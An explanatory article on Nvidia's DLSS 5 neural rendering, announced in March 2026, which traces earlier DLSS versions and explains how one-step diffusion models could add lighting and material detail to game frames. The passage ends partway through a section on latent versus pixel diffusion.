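# DLSS 5: Nvidia's neural rendering for games

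## What Nvidia announced in March 2026

DLSS 5 (Deep Learning Super Sampling) is a graphics technology from the American chip company Nvidia. It uses a generative AI model, related to those that make pictures from text prompts, to add realistic lighting and material detail to each frame of a video game as someone plays it. According to Jon Peddie Research, Nvidia introduced DLSS in September 2018 to render games at low resolution and have AI reconstruct a sharper picture. Later versions, up to DLSS 4.5 in January 2026, added other ways to display more pixels and frames without more computing work. These earlier versions were mainly meant to make games run faster, whereas DLSS 5 is meant to change how they look.

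Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, announced DLSS 5 on 16 March 2026 in the keynote at GTC, the company's annual conference. The keynote lasted well over two hours and was mostly about data centres, AI agents and robots, with about two and a half minutes on DLSS 5. According to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026), Huang introduced "neural rendering" as the fusion of 3D graphics and artificial intelligence, played a video with no narration, and then explained the video in a few sentences.

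Huang based his explanation on what he called structured data, which in a game means the objects in the 3D scene, their shapes and their positions. A conventional renderer turns the same scene into the same picture every time, but a generative model works with probabilities, so its output can look very real and still be hard to predict. Huang's idea was to let the scene control the model. Thacker (2026), writing for the computer-graphics site CG Channel, described the result as a hybrid of conventional real-time graphics and generated video. Huang expected the same combination to spread through "one industry after another", and then turned to business databases. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has just shown off DLSS 5 coming this fall* (2026) called the segment an "almost entirely contextless teaser", which seems fair. Most of the context came in a written announcement on the same day.

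### The games, the partners and the two graphics cards

HotHardware's *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Paints Game Graphics With AI-Infused Photorealistic Details* (2026) lists clips from four games in the keynote video: *Resident Evil Requiem*, *Hogwarts Legacy*, *Starfield* and *EA Sports FC 26*. In separate demos, journalists could switch DLSS 5 on and off themselves. Ryan Shrout (2026), a hardware analyst, did so in *Hogwarts Legacy*, *Starfield*, *Assassin's Creed Shadows*, *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion Remastered* and Zorah, Nvidia's own demonstration scene. Zorah is a 300-gigabyte courtyard that took 20 full-time artists to build.

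In the written announcement, Nvidia named nine publishers and developers that would support the technology: Bethesda, Capcom, Hotta Studio, NetEase, NCSoft, S-Game, Tencent, Ubisoft and Warner Bros. Games. It also named fifteen games, including all the commercial titles above except the football game, whose publisher, Electronic Arts, was not on the partner list either. Nvidia promised a release in the autumn. The first game with the technology was the basketball title *NBA 2K27*, on 3 September. Nvidia had not mentioned the game or its publisher, 2K, in the announcement.

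Huang's best-known phrase, "DLSS 5 is the GPT moment for graphics", also comes from the announcement, though he did not use it on stage. GPT is the family of language models behind ChatGPT, which Huang credited in the keynote with starting the generative AI era, so the phrase amounts to a prediction that graphics will now change as abruptly as text did. Huang uses the comparison freely. In the same keynote, he said that healthcare was going through its "ChatGPT moment" and that the ChatGPT moment of self-driving cars had arrived.

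Each machine used for the live demonstrations had two GeForce RTX 5090s, the most powerful graphics card Nvidia sold to players. One card ran the game and the other ran only the DLSS 5 model. PC Gamer put the price of each card at about $4,000. In Tom's Hardware's *We got a first look at Nvidia's DLSS 5*, Jeff Kampman gave each card's power draw as 575 watts and reported Nvidia's explanation that it had not yet begun to optimise the model for speed. Nvidia told reporters that the released version would need only one card, and PC Gamer heard that a one-card version was already running in the lab. Engadget guessed in *NVIDIA claims DLSS 5 will deliver 'photoreal' image quality with AI* (2026) that this card would have to be nearly as powerful as two 5090s.

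The demonstrations did not make clear how much of the improvement came from DLSS 5. Engadget wrote that the keynote clips appeared to compare DLSS 5 with games that had every DLSS feature switched off. It could not tell how much DLSS 5 would add to a game already running DLSS 4.5 and path tracing, the most demanding kind of lighting, with everything turned on. The live demonstrations helped a little, but their starting points varied. *Resident Evil Requiem* ran with path tracing, and Tom's Hardware saw clear gains in *Hogwarts Legacy* and *Assassin's Creed Shadows*, which both already used ray tracing. *Starfield*, where the change was among the most dramatic, has no ray tracing. Nobody outside Nvidia had yet compared DLSS 5 with the best picture the older methods could produce. Many players who saw the clips simply disliked the result.

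### How a game draws a frame

A game stores its world in the computer's memory as a description of objects, lights and a virtual camera. The objects have surfaces made of small triangles, and each surface has a material, which is a set of images and numbers for properties such as colour and roughness. Rendering turns this description into a frame, a flat picture from the camera's point of view. When the player moves, the game engine (the software that runs the world) updates the description, and the graphics card renders a new frame.

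Rasterization is the oldest fast way of doing this. For each triangle, the card calculates which pixels the triangle covers. Where several triangles cover the same pixel, it keeps the one nearest the camera. It then runs a short program, called a shader, to compute the pixel's colour from the material and the lights. This is fast because the card can treat each triangle almost in isolation, but that isolation also makes it hard to reproduce how light travels between objects. A shader colouring a patch of tabletop, for example, has no built-in way to detect a vase between the table and the lamp. Developers work around this with many tricks, such as rendering the scene a second time from the lamp's position to find what its light cannot reach, or computing a room's lighting before the game ships and storing it as an image.

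Ray tracing directly checks whether the vase blocks the lamp's light. The card follows a straight line from the patch of tabletop towards the lamp, and if the line hits the vase, the patch is in shadow. To work out what a polished floor reflects, the card follows a line that bounces off it. Nvidia's cards have had dedicated circuits for this since 2018, but following rays still takes a lot of computation, so most games with ray tracing rasterize what the camera sees and trace rays only for a few effects such as reflections or shadows.

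Path tracing uses rays to calculate all the lighting in a scene. Each path starts at the camera and bounces off several surfaces, leaving each one in a randomly chosen direction and gathering light as it goes. The pixel's colour is the average over many such paths. Since the directions are random, a pixel with few paths comes out too bright or too dark by chance, and the picture looks grainy. With N independent paths per pixel, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the grain takes four times as many paths, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Film studios can trace that many, but a game traces only a handful per pixel and then uses a denoiser to reduce the remaining grain. Ray Reconstruction, one of the earlier DLSS features, is such a denoiser.

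Many engines render in two stages. For each pixel, they first store the visible surface's base colour before lighting, the direction it faces, its distance from the camera, and often its roughness. They then compute the lighting. The stored data, which the player never sees, is called the G-buffer (short for "geometry buffer"). A white wall in shadow appears grey in the finished frame, but the G-buffer records it as white. A program with access only to the finished frame has to infer whether the wall is white and in shadow or grey and well lit.

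Engines also produce motion vectors, which record how far each pixel's content has moved on the screen since the previous frame, say twelve pixels to the right and two down. The engine calculates them from the current and previous positions of the camera and each object. A program that processes the frame can use them to find the same spot on a character's cheek in the previous frame and treat it the same way. Ordinary motion vectors follow surfaces, so they don't record a shadow moving across a still wall. In March, Nvidia named each frame's colour and motion vectors as the inputs to DLSS 5.

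All of this has to fit into the frame time, the number of milliseconds the computer needs for one frame. This is 1,000 divided by the frame rate, so 60 frames per second allow 16.7 milliseconds and 120 allow 8.3. A 4K picture, the highest resolution DLSS 5 supports, has 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, or about 8.3 million. At 60 frames per second that leaves an average of two billionths of a second per pixel, which is possible only because graphics cards process thousands of pixels at once. Frame time is also the fairest way to measure how much an extra rendering step slows a game, because the drop in frame rate depends on how fast the game was already running. If a game takes 12 milliseconds per frame and a new effect adds 4, the frame rate drops from 83 to about 63. If the game takes 30 milliseconds per frame, the same effect lowers the frame rate only from 33 to 29.

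AI models run mostly on the Tensor Cores, separate circuits on Nvidia's chips that multiply large grids of numbers, known as matrices. A neural network spends nearly all its time on this operation. Tom's Hardware credits the Tensor Cores with the "surprisingly low computational cost" of the pixels and frames that earlier DLSS versions add. But they share the chip, its memory and its power supply with the circuits that render the game. If the player has only one card, the model has to run within the same frame time as everything else. The March machines had a second card, so the model took no time from the card rendering the game.

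### Why skin and hair are difficult

Nvidia's examples of what games get wrong are nearly always people, especially their skin and hair. A painted metal door is fairly easy to render because light bounces off its surface. Skin is harder because it is slightly translucent. Some light enters it, scatters among the layers underneath, and comes out some distance away, usually redder. This effect, called subsurface scattering, softens the edge between the lit and shaded sides of a face and makes an ear glow red when the sun is behind it. Without it, skin looks like plastic or clay. Computing it properly would require the graphics card to trace light through the skin, so games commonly just blur the lighting across the skin a little.

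Hair has a similar problem. When a light is behind someone's head, some of it passes through the outer strands and some glances off them, creating a bright rim. A head has roughly a hundred thousand strands, each thinner than a pixel at most distances, so games often replace them with flat strips that carry a picture of hair. A strip can have the right colour but still respond wrongly to light from behind, because it lacks the individual strands that would catch the light. Tom's Hardware noticed the difference in *Hogwarts Legacy*, where students in front of sunlit windows had a convincing rim of light around their hair with DLSS 5 on and none with it off.

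Light reaches an open surface from all sides, but less of it gets into a crease, a corner or the fold of a sleeve. The resulting darkening is called ambient occlusion. A contact shadow is the narrow dark line where one thing rests on or almost touches another, such as a cup on a table or a collar against a neck. Few people would notice either in a photograph, but they do notice when these shadows are missing, because objects seem to float. Games estimate both, often from the depth of neighbouring pixels, and the estimates miss a lot. Shrout's favourite example from the demonstrations was a coffee maker on a counter in *Starfield*. It looked flat and faded into the background with DLSS 5 off, but Shrout thought that it and the clutter around it belonged in a room once DLSS 5 was on.

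Programmers have long known how to compute all these effects, and films use them heavily, but games have too little time to compute them. Nvidia compared the 16 milliseconds available for a game frame with the minutes or hours that a photorealistic film frame can take. A film frame that takes an hour has 216,000 times as long as a frame in a game running at 60 frames per second. By Nvidia's count, the computing power of its graphics cards grew 375,000-fold between 2001 and 2025, but games still do not look like films. Shrout recalls about ten demonstrations over the years that each showed only a photorealistic head, with no hair, body or surroundings, because rendering the head took all the hardware's computing power.

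In the article that accompanied the September release, Nvidia argued that a game frame would fall short of photorealism even if the developer could trace an infinite number of rays. The rays would show exactly how light falls on the scene, but the scene itself represents hair as flat strips and skin as a single layer instead of several. *DLSS 5*, the overview from Nvidia's research division, also says that memory and speed both limit how much detail artists can put into a scene. If that is right, a faster card with better ray tracing would not be enough by itself. Someone would have to build and store the missing detail, or something would have to add it afterwards.

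### Huang's two claims

People often say Huang claimed both that DLSS 5 gives more realism and that it does so with less computation. The evidence is stronger for one claim than for the other.

In the keynote, Huang called the generative half of the system "probabilistic, yet highly realistic" and the resulting content "beautiful" and "amazing as well as controllable". The written statement has a stronger promise of "a dramatic leap in visual realism" that preserves the control artists need. Huang was saying that a game could look like generated video and still show the scene its makers designed.

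OnMSFT, a technology news site, reported that Huang explained in the keynote how DLSS 5 reduces the computing power needed for realistic visuals. The transcript has no such statement about DLSS 5. The report may be based on Huang's remarks that day about falling computing costs, which concerned Nvidia's data-centre business and its CUDA programming platform.

The closest statement from Huang himself came two months earlier, at a press session during the CES trade show in January 2026. Ben Hardwidge of the hardware site Club386 asked whether the traditional rendering power of graphics cards would ever make a big jump again. Club386's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told me how AI will dominate PC gaming* (2026) reports his answer. Huang said that chips had reached their physical limits and that in future "we'll do more and more computation on fewer and fewer pixels". Those pixels would be "insanely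 beautiful", and AI would infer what must be around them. Huang was speaking about graphics in general and did not mention DLSS 5. His remark also fits the older DLSS features better, since they fill in pixels the game never rendered. DLSS 5, as Nvidia described it in March, starts from a frame the game has already rendered and changes how it looks.

"Less computation" could also mean either that a game needs less work per frame with DLSS 5 on than with it off, as players had come to expect from DLSS, or that DLSS 5 needs less work than conventional rendering would to reach the same realism. Nvidia wrote in its announcement that real-time rendering cannot close the gap to film "through brute force alone", which points to the second meaning. Engadget similarly understood Huang to be offering something like Hollywood quality without a studio's hardware. The second claim could be true even if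 every game ran slower with DLSS 5 on.

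## How earlier DLSS versions save rendering work

Every DLSS feature before DLSS 5 lets the graphics card skip part of the rendering and uses a neural network to estimate what is missing. With DLSS 1 and 2, the card skips some of the pixels. DLSS 3 also lets it skip whole frames, and DLSS 3.5 lets it skip some rays of light as well. The network takes time to run, so a feature speeds up a game only if the network is quicker than the rendering it replaces.

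### DLSS 1: a network for each game

A game normally samples the scene at one point per pixel. If the edge of a roof crosses a pixel, the pixel should be a mix of roof and sky, but a single sample returns one or the other, so the edge looks like a staircase. This is called aliasing. The simple fix is supersampling, which averages many samples per pixel but takes many times as much computation.

Nvidia trained DLSS 1 to imitate supersampling. In Nvidia's *DLSS* (2018), an interview for game developers, Andrew Edelsten of Nvidia explained that the company fed the network thousands of ordinary frames from a game and compared its output with "perfect frames". The network learned to infer an image with 64 samples per pixel from an image with one. Edelsten (2019), in *NVIDIA DLSS*, described how Nvidia then repeated the training to teach the network to add pixels, which let the game render below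 the screen's resolution. For a 4K screen, DLSS 1 typically started from 3.5 to 5.5 million pixels instead of the full 8.3 million.

The network was a convolutional autoencoder. Its encoder passed small filters over the image to pick out features such as edges and shapes. Its decoder turned those features back into colours, smoothing the edges and sharpening the detail.

DLSS 1's main weakness was that it worked mostly from a single frame. If the wires of a fence are thinner than the gaps between samples, some of them are missing from the frame, and the network has to guess where they are. In the 2020 talk *DLSS 2.0*, Nvidia researcher Edward Liu said that such networks "hallucinate" new pixels. The guesses may differ from what the game would have rendered, and they may change from one frame to the next, which makes the detail flicker. The problem is worse when the network has less input.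 At 1080p it had only 1.0 to 1.5 million pixels to start from, and after players complained of blur, Edelsten conceded that the results at that resolution in *Battlefield V* were "not where we want them".

Training a network for each game also caused problems. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia announces DLSS 2.0 to appease fans over next gen GPU delays* reports that Nvidia itself said the approach assumed everything in a game is predictable. Sparks and smoke are unpredictable, and a network that had learned to handle them in one game had to be retrained for the next.

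DLSS 1 also needed a fixed amount of time per frame. Nvidia disabled it when a game rendered frames faster than the network could run, and Edelsten expected the best results in games running below about 60 frames per second.

### DLSS 2: samples from past frames

DLSS 2, released in March 2020, fills in missing detail from earlier frames. The engine shifts the camera by a different fraction of a pixel in each frame, a technique called jitter. A wire that falls between the samples in one frame will probably cover a sample in one of the next few. If the game renders a quarter of the pixels, four frames contain as many samples as one frame at full resolution, and every sample is a real measurement of the scene.

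Combining the samples is easy while nothing moves, but DLSS 2 needs motion vectors when something does. According to *NVIDIA DLSS 2.0* (Burnes, 2020), the network uses the new low-resolution frame, that frame's motion vectors and its own previous high-resolution output. DLSS first moves the previous output along the motion vectors to line it up with the new frame. The network then combines the two pixel by pixel. The player sees the result, and DLSS keeps a copy for the next frame.

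Old samples go out of date when a character steps aside and uncovers a wall, or when a shadow moves, which the motion vectors do not record. If the old colour stays in the picture, the character or shadow leaves a faint trail, called ghosting. Before DLSS 2, games used a hand-written rule to prevent this. If an old colour fell outside the range of the neighbouring pixels in the new frame, the program forced it back into that range. Liu showed that this rule also destroys correct detail. If the new frame's samples miss a bright wire, its colour lies outside the neighbours' range, so the rule removes it. The loss is greater at low resolution because the neighbours are further apart.

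DLSS 2 replaced the rule with a convolutional autoencoder, which Nvidia trained on tens of thousands of high-quality images. The network learned to match pictures rendered offline at 16K, which has sixteen times as many pixels as 4K. Out-of-date samples cause much the same faults in every game, so one network could now work for all of them. It reduced ghosting, but trails behind moving objects remained a typical DLSS fault for years.

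In Liu's talk, a test scene ran at 48 frames per second at 1080p and 89 at 540p, which has a quarter of the pixels. When DLSS 2 enlarged the 540p picture to 1080p, the scene ran at 86. DLSS thus cut the time per frame from 20.8 milliseconds to 11.6, of which the network took about 0.4. At 4K, the network took 1.5 milliseconds on an RTX 2080 Ti, the fastest GeForce card of the time. Rendering the test scene at 540p still took more than half as long as at 1080p, because part of the work in a frame does not depend on resolution.

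Players choose how many pixels the game renders by selecting a DLSS mode. For a 4K screen, HotHardware's *NVIDIA Brings DLSS 2.0 To GeForce RTX GPUs* lists Quality, which renders at 1440p, Balanced, at about 1250p, and Performance, at 1080p. These modes render 44, 34 and 25 per cent of the screen's pixels, respectively.

### DLSS 3: a frame between two frames

DLSS 3 arrived in autumn 2022 with the RTX 40 cards and added Frame Generation, which creates a new frame between two consecutive frames from the game. Nvidia's announcement lists four inputs: the two frames, engine data such as motion vectors and depth, and an optical flow field. Optical flow is an estimate of movement made from the images alone, by finding where each part of the first frame appears in the second. A dedicated circuit on the RTX 40 cards calculated it.

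Frame Generation needs both motion vectors and optical flow because each handles some motion that the other gets wrong. Nvidia's example is a motorcyclist seen from behind. The motion vectors accurately track the road as it moves past, but the rider's shadow travels with the bike, so it hardly moves on the screen. With motion vectors alone, every inserted frame would move the shadow backwards with the road and every rendered frame would put it back, so the shadow would stutter. Optical flow captures the shadow correctly. The network determines how to use the two sources for each pixel and produces the finished frame.

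Frame Generation slightly less than doubles the displayed frame rate. HWCooling's *DLSS 4.5 brings 6× frame generation and better image quality* explains that the card spends some of its time running the network, so it renders slightly fewer frames. At 4K, an inserted frame took about 3.25 milliseconds on an RTX 4090. Frame Generation helps even when the processor is the bottleneck, as in *Microsoft Flight Simulator*, because the graphics card can make the extra frames without new work from the game's simulation.

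Text and gauges often cause errors in generated frames. In its technical report on DLSS 4, Nvidia explains that researchers had mostly developed frame interpolation on camera footage, which has no health bars or floating name tags. Motion vectors usually leave these out. A game could draw them separately at the higher frame rate, but a name tag has to follow its character, so the game would also need to update the character's position at that rate, which is work Frame Generation is meant to avoid.

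### Why inserted frames do not make a game respond faster

Suppose a game renders 60 frames per second and the player clicks to fire a gun. The engine reads the click when it prepares its next frame, which is the first that can show the shot. An inserted frame is only a blend of the rendered frames on either side of it. Inserted frames make motion smoother, because a car crossing the screen moves in smaller steps, but the game still reads the mouse 60 times a second.

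Interpolation makes the game respond more slowly. The card cannot make a frame between rendered frames A and B until B is finished, so it has to hold B back while it shows the inserted frame. With one inserted frame and even spacing, B appears at least half a render interval late, which is 8.3 milliseconds at 60 rendered frames per second. With five inserted frames, the wait is five sixths of an interval, or 13.9 milliseconds. The network's processing time adds to this delay.

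*PatchEX* (Dixit and Sarangi, 2024) derives a similar result for a screen that refreshes at fixed intervals. If the refresh interval is D and the game takes R to render a frame, where R is between D and 2D, interpolation delays the rendered frame by 3D − R. On a 90 Hz screen, D is 11.1 milliseconds, so the delay is between 11.1 and 22.2 milliseconds. The paper cites research in which people noticed delays of only 3 to 5 milliseconds.

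The research describing this delay promotes a competing method, extrapolation, which predicts the next frame from past frames alone and so holds nothing back. But interpolation causes a delay whoever calculates it, because it needs the next rendered frame before it can generate the one in between. *GFFE* (2024), another extrapolation paper, names DLSS 3 among the methods that have this delay. Extrapolation's drawback is picture quality, since past frames contain nothing about what is just coming into view. *No-Reference Rendered Video Quality Assessment* (2025) compared both approaches in two game scenes and recommended pure interpolation only for games in which delay matters less.

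Nvidia nevertheless advertises lower delays with DLSS. This is compatible with all this because its measurements include Reflex, a feature that stops the processor from preparing frames too early and leaving them in a queue. In the shooter *The Finals*, Reflex cut the delay from 56 to 27 milliseconds. Super Resolution also reduces the delay because it lets the game itself render more frames. In Nvidia's technical report, the role-playing game *Avowed* went from 35 to 215 frames per second with DLSS 4, while the delay fell from 114 to 43 milliseconds. If three in four of those frames were inserted, the game was rendering about 54 frames per second. The quicker response comes from that rise from 35 to 54, probably with help from Reflex, and not from the other 161 frames.

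Nvidia's Reflex Frame Warp shifts a finished frame just before display to match the latest mouse movement, which cut latency in *The Finals* to 14 milliseconds. It can turn the view, but it cannot show a gunshot until the engine has processed it.

### DLSS 3.5: fewer rays

Ray Reconstruction, the denoiser introduced with DLSS 3.5 in 2023, replaced denoisers that programmers had tuned by hand, often a separate one for each effect, such as reflections or shadows. These older denoisers averaged each pixel with its neighbours and with earlier frames. Reusing earlier frames can cause the same kind of error as in DLSS 2. In *Cyberpunk 2077*, for example, lighting from earlier frames left a false glow around a car with its headlights on.

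Games that also used Super Resolution had another problem. The denoisers ran before the upscaler, at the low resolution, and blurred the lighting. The upscaler could then sharpen the outline of a puddle but not the reflection in it.

Ray Reconstruction denoises and upscales in one network, which turns the grainy low-resolution frame and data from the game engine into a clean frame at full resolution. Nvidia trained it on five times as much data as DLSS 3, using images rendered offline with far more computation than a game can do in real time. A game may run faster if the network replaces several denoisers, but may run slightly slower if it has little ray tracing.

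Nvidia later admitted that the original network had reached its limits. It produced ghosting and smeared, "painterly" surfaces. Part of the trouble is that relying on many past frames keeps the picture steady but makes the lighting slow to change when, for example, someone switches off a lamp.

### DLSS 4 and 4.5: transformers and more inserted frames

With DLSS 4, in January 2025, Nvidia replaced the convolutional networks for Super Resolution and Ray Reconstruction with transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT. A convolutional filter covers a small patch of the image, while a transformer calculates how relevant each part of the image is to every other part, across the whole frame and several earlier frames. This suits path tracing, where the most useful samples for a pixel may be far from it. The Ray Reconstruction transformer runs in a similar time to its predecessor despite doing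 four times as much computation, partly because it uses 8-bit numbers, which recent Tensor Cores multiply quickly.

DLSS 4 also introduced Multi Frame Generation, which inserts up to three frames after each rendered one on RTX 50 cards. DLSS 3 would have had to repeat all its work for each inserted frame, so Nvidia split the network in two. The larger part runs once for each pair of rendered frames, and a much smaller part runs once for each inserted frame. According to Nvidia (2025), an AI model also replaced the optical flow circuit. The average time per inserted frame fell to about one millisecond, though Nvidia measured this on an RTX 5090, which is faster than the RTX 4090 it had used for DLSS 3. With so many frames, it is essential that they are evenly spaced, so the card's display circuits now control the timing instead of the processor.

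DLSS 4.5 came out in stages during 2026. The Super Resolution update in January added a second transformer that needs five times as much computation as the first. The new model works with the engine's own brightness values. Earlier versions compressed bright values onto a logarithmic scale, which reduced flicker but dulled neon signs and reflections. Nvidia (2026) illustrated the update with examples of faults in DLSS 4: trails behind fast objects in *Oblivion Remastered*, jagged edges in *Indiana Jones and the Great Circle* and a shimmering table in *Kingdom Come: Deliverance 2*. The new model slows down RTX 20 and 30 series cards more because they cannot process 8-bit numbers the way newer cards do, and Nvidia suggested that their owners might prefer the old model.

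Ray Reconstruction did not get its second transformer until August. In June, DSOGaming had complained of ghosting in most of the recent games that used the feature, including *Resident Evil Requiem*. With the update, Nvidia (2026) showed scenes from *Indiana Jones* in which the trails behind falling snow had almost disappeared.

In the spring, Multi Frame Generation went up to five inserted frames for each rendered one, which Nvidia calls 6X. A dynamic mode continually adjusts the number to match the monitor's refresh rate. Inserting more frames causes more errors, and Wccftech notes that trails are more common above 2X. It also leaves less time for rendering the game. Going from 4X to 6X would raise the displayed frame rate by 50 per cent if the extra frames took no time to generate, but Nvidia promises at most 35 per cent at 4K with path tracing. Even in the best case, then, the game renders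 about 10 per cent fewer frames than at 4X.

### 23 of every 24 pixels

When it announced DLSS 5, Nvidia said that DLSS 4.5 uses AI to draw 23 of every 24 pixels on the screen. The figure combines two savings. At 4K in Performance mode, the game renders a quarter of the pixels in a frame, and in 6X mode it renders one displayed frame in six. The game therefore renders 1/24 of the pixels, and AI supplies the rest. Over six displayed frames, the game renders 2.1 million of the 49.8 million pixels shown.

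The same calculation works for each earlier version in Performance mode with the most inserted frames it allows:

| Version | Pixels rendered in a rendered frame | Displayed frames that the game renders | Share rendered | Share from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLSS 2 | 1/4 | all | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| DLSS 3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 7/8 |
| DLSS 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 15/16 |
| DLSS 4.5 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/24 | 23/24 |

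The figure applies only to those settings. In Quality mode with one inserted frame, the game renders 4/9 times 1/2, or two-ninths, of the displayed pixels. The share of pixels rendered also doesn't measure how much work is saved. DLSS 4 can display sixteen pixels for each one rendered, but the largest gain in displayed frame rate in Nvidia's technical report is 8.2 times. Even the rendered pixels don't reach the screen unchanged, because the network recalculates every pixel in each frame it enlarges, so they are better understood as measurements that the network works from.

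### What reconstruction can and cannot add

All these versions use reconstruction, in which AI approximates an image that the conventional renderer could have produced with more work. Super Resolution approximates the same frame rendered with many more samples. Ray Reconstruction approximates the same frame rendered with many more rays, and Nvidia's comparison pictures used tens of thousands of samples per pixel. Frame Generation approximates the frame the game would have rendered at that moment if it had been running faster.

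In each case, given enough time, someone can produce the image and use it as a reference. Training then consists of running the network on the quickly rendered input, measuring how far its output is from the reference, and adjusting the network to reduce the difference. Testers can measure the finished product in the same way. Henry Lin, a product manager at Nvidia, told the trade publication GamesBeat, "We always anchor to the ground truth", by which Lin meant what a card can render without DLSS (*Nvidia's DLSS 4.5 shows how AI upscaling is reshaping the future*, 2026).

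Nvidia also says that Performance mode can look better than native rendering (rendering at the screen's full resolution). This is possible because a native frame usually has one sample per pixel, while the reference image that the network approximates has many. By combining samples from several frames, the network can come closer to the reference than a native frame does.

The reference image is the main limit on what the network can learn to improve, because it shows the same scene as the input, with the same shapes and materials. If the artists built a character's hair from flat strips, the 16K reference shows flat strips too, only with cleaner edges. A network that turned them into separate strands would score worse in training, because the strands would count as errors, so even a perfect network would leave the hair flat. The better skin and hair that Nvidia advertised for DLSS 4's Ray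 Reconstruction transformer come from preserving fine detail and lighting that the path tracer had computed and the older network had smeared.

Reconstruction can still make a game more realistic indirectly. A player who saves ten milliseconds per frame can use them for path tracing, which brings the game closer to the best picture its renderer can produce from its scene. Nvidia has long promoted DLSS on that basis. To go beyond that picture, a network needs a different target. In September, Nvidia made the same distinction, describing the earlier features as "reconstructing existing scene data" and DLSS 5 as generating lighting and material detail that developers had been forced to leave out.

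## How DLSS 5 generates lighting and materials

DLSS 5 learned what its output should look like from images of the real world, whereas the earlier features learned from slower, better renderings of games. In *DLSS 5*, Nvidia's research division describes the model as a source of "appearance priors learned from real-world visual data". A prior is an expectation held before examining a particular case. For example, people who have often seen others standing in front of the sun expect their ears to glow red, even without knowing how light scatters in tissue. A network can learn this pattern from real images and apply it to a game character.

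DLSS 5 generates lighting and materials with a diffusion model, the type of network behind most AI image generators. Ordinary diffusion models take dozens of steps to produce an image, which is too slow for a game, so Nvidia's model produces each frame in a single step. It also works directly on pixels, while most others work on a compressed version of the image.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

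A diffusion model learns by cleaning up pictures that its developers have deliberately spoiled with noise. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Pixels*, a paper mostly from the games company Roblox, give the equations for a common version called flow matching. The noisy picture z is a mixture:

z = (1 − σ)x + σε

Here x is the clean picture, written as a list of pixel values, and ε is an equally long list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise level σ ranges from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise).

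The network f receives the noisy picture, the noise level and usually a condition c, such as a text prompt. Its output, x̂, is an estimate of the clean picture:

x̂ = f(z, σ, c)

Training compares the direction from the clean picture to the noise, called the velocity, with the direction that follows from the network's estimate:

v = ε − x = (z − x)/σ  and  v̂ = (z − x̂)/σ

L = average of ‖v̂ − v‖²

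The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared differences over all pixel values. L averages this sum over many pictures, noise patterns and noise levels, and training adjusts the network to make L smaller. Since v̂ − v equals (x − x̂)/σ, L is the squared error in the predicted clean picture divided by σ², so the same error counts for more when there is little noise. Song and colleagues keep σ from falling below 0.05 in this division, because dividing by almost zero would make training unstable.

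To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves a short distance towards the network's current estimate:

new z = z − Δv̂

Δ is how much the noise level drops in that step, or 1/50 if there are fifty equal steps. If a pixel has a clean value of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, then at σ = 0.25 the noisy pixel is 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5. The velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Removing all the remaining noise at once gives 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.8, the clean value.

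One step is enough in this example only because the true velocity is known. A real network has to estimate it, and at the start its only information about the image is the condition. If the prompt asks for a dog, the starting noise could become a black dog facing left or a brown one facing right. The estimate with the smallest average squared error is a mixture of all the possible dogs, which looks like a smudge. After a short step towards the smudge, the picture contains a faint structure that fits some dogs better than others. The next estimate therefore averages over fewer dogs, and by the last steps only one is left.

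### One step instead of fifty

Song and colleagues use fifty steps for most of their models, and the steps cannot run in parallel because each needs the result of the previous one. Many generators also run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, then exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. At 60 frames per second, each of fifty runs would have to finish in a third of a millisecond, even if the game took no time. The largest model in *Back to Pixels*, which has about 15 billion adjustable numbers, takes 192 seconds to make 21 frames on a B200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, or about nine seconds per frame. Each frame has only a fifth as many pixels as a 4K picture.

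Graphics researchers already knew that generative networks were hard to run in real time. *Neural Image Space Tessellation effect* (2026), a paper from the month before Nvidia's announcement, describes a network that smooths the angular outlines of simple 3D models. The network's developers decided against a generative design because repeated sampling was too hard to speed up for real-time rendering.

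A one-step model goes straight from σ = 1 to σ = 0, so it runs the network once per frame. If the network is trained only to minimise squared error, it will produce a blurry average of the possible pictures. The average is much less blurry in a game than with a text prompt, because the rendered frame already fixes the character's pose, clothes and surroundings. But the frame doesn't determine small details, such as the exact position of a pore or the way a lock of hair splits into strands. Averaging over all the possible positions of the pores gives smooth skin, which is the plastic look that DLSS 5 is supposed to remove.

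Most published methods avoid this by distillation, in which a fast "student" network learns from a slow "teacher". In *Generative World Renderer at the Speed of Play*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe how they did this for AlayaRenderer-Flash, which turns G-buffers into finished frames. Their teacher took fifty steps and ran the network twice in each. They first trained a student to reproduce the combined result of the two runs in a single run. Then they reduced the number of steps to 32, 16, 8 and finally 4, retraining the student each time to cover a longer distance per step, because going directly to four steps had made training unstable.

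The student then had to work from its own earlier frames, as it would in a game, while another method, Mean Flow Distillation, refined its output. Such methods compare the student's whole range of pictures with the teacher's. A sharp face can therefore score well even if its pores are in slightly different places, but a blurred average scores badly because the teacher never makes blurred faces. Lin and colleagues had tried distribution matching distillation, a better-known method of this type, but it was unstable and produced false colours.

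Cutting the steps still removed fine detail. Lin and colleagues restored some of it with adversarial training, in which a second network learns to distinguish the student's output from the images it should resemble, and the student learns to make the two harder to distinguish. They gave this training a low weight to keep it from disrupting the rest.

*RenderFlow*, published in January 2026, describes a different way to render in one step. Its network learns to go directly from the G-buffers to the final image instead of starting from random noise. The G-buffers already have the same shapes in the same places as the final image, so the network has less to change. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used distillation to get down to one or two steps. One-step rendering was therefore an active research area when DLSS 5 came out, and Nvidia had several known methods to choose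 from.

### Pixels instead of a compressed code

Most image and video generators run their diffusion steps on a latent, a grid of numbers much smaller than the picture, rather than on pixels. A separate network, the encoder, compresses the picture into a latent, and a decoder turns the diffusion model's result back into a picture. In Wan 2.1, the open video model that AlayaRenderer and Song's largest model both started from, the latent has one-eighth of the picture's width and height and combines four frames into one. This compression made it practical to train large models, and the tradeoff is usually worthwhile for short clips made offline.

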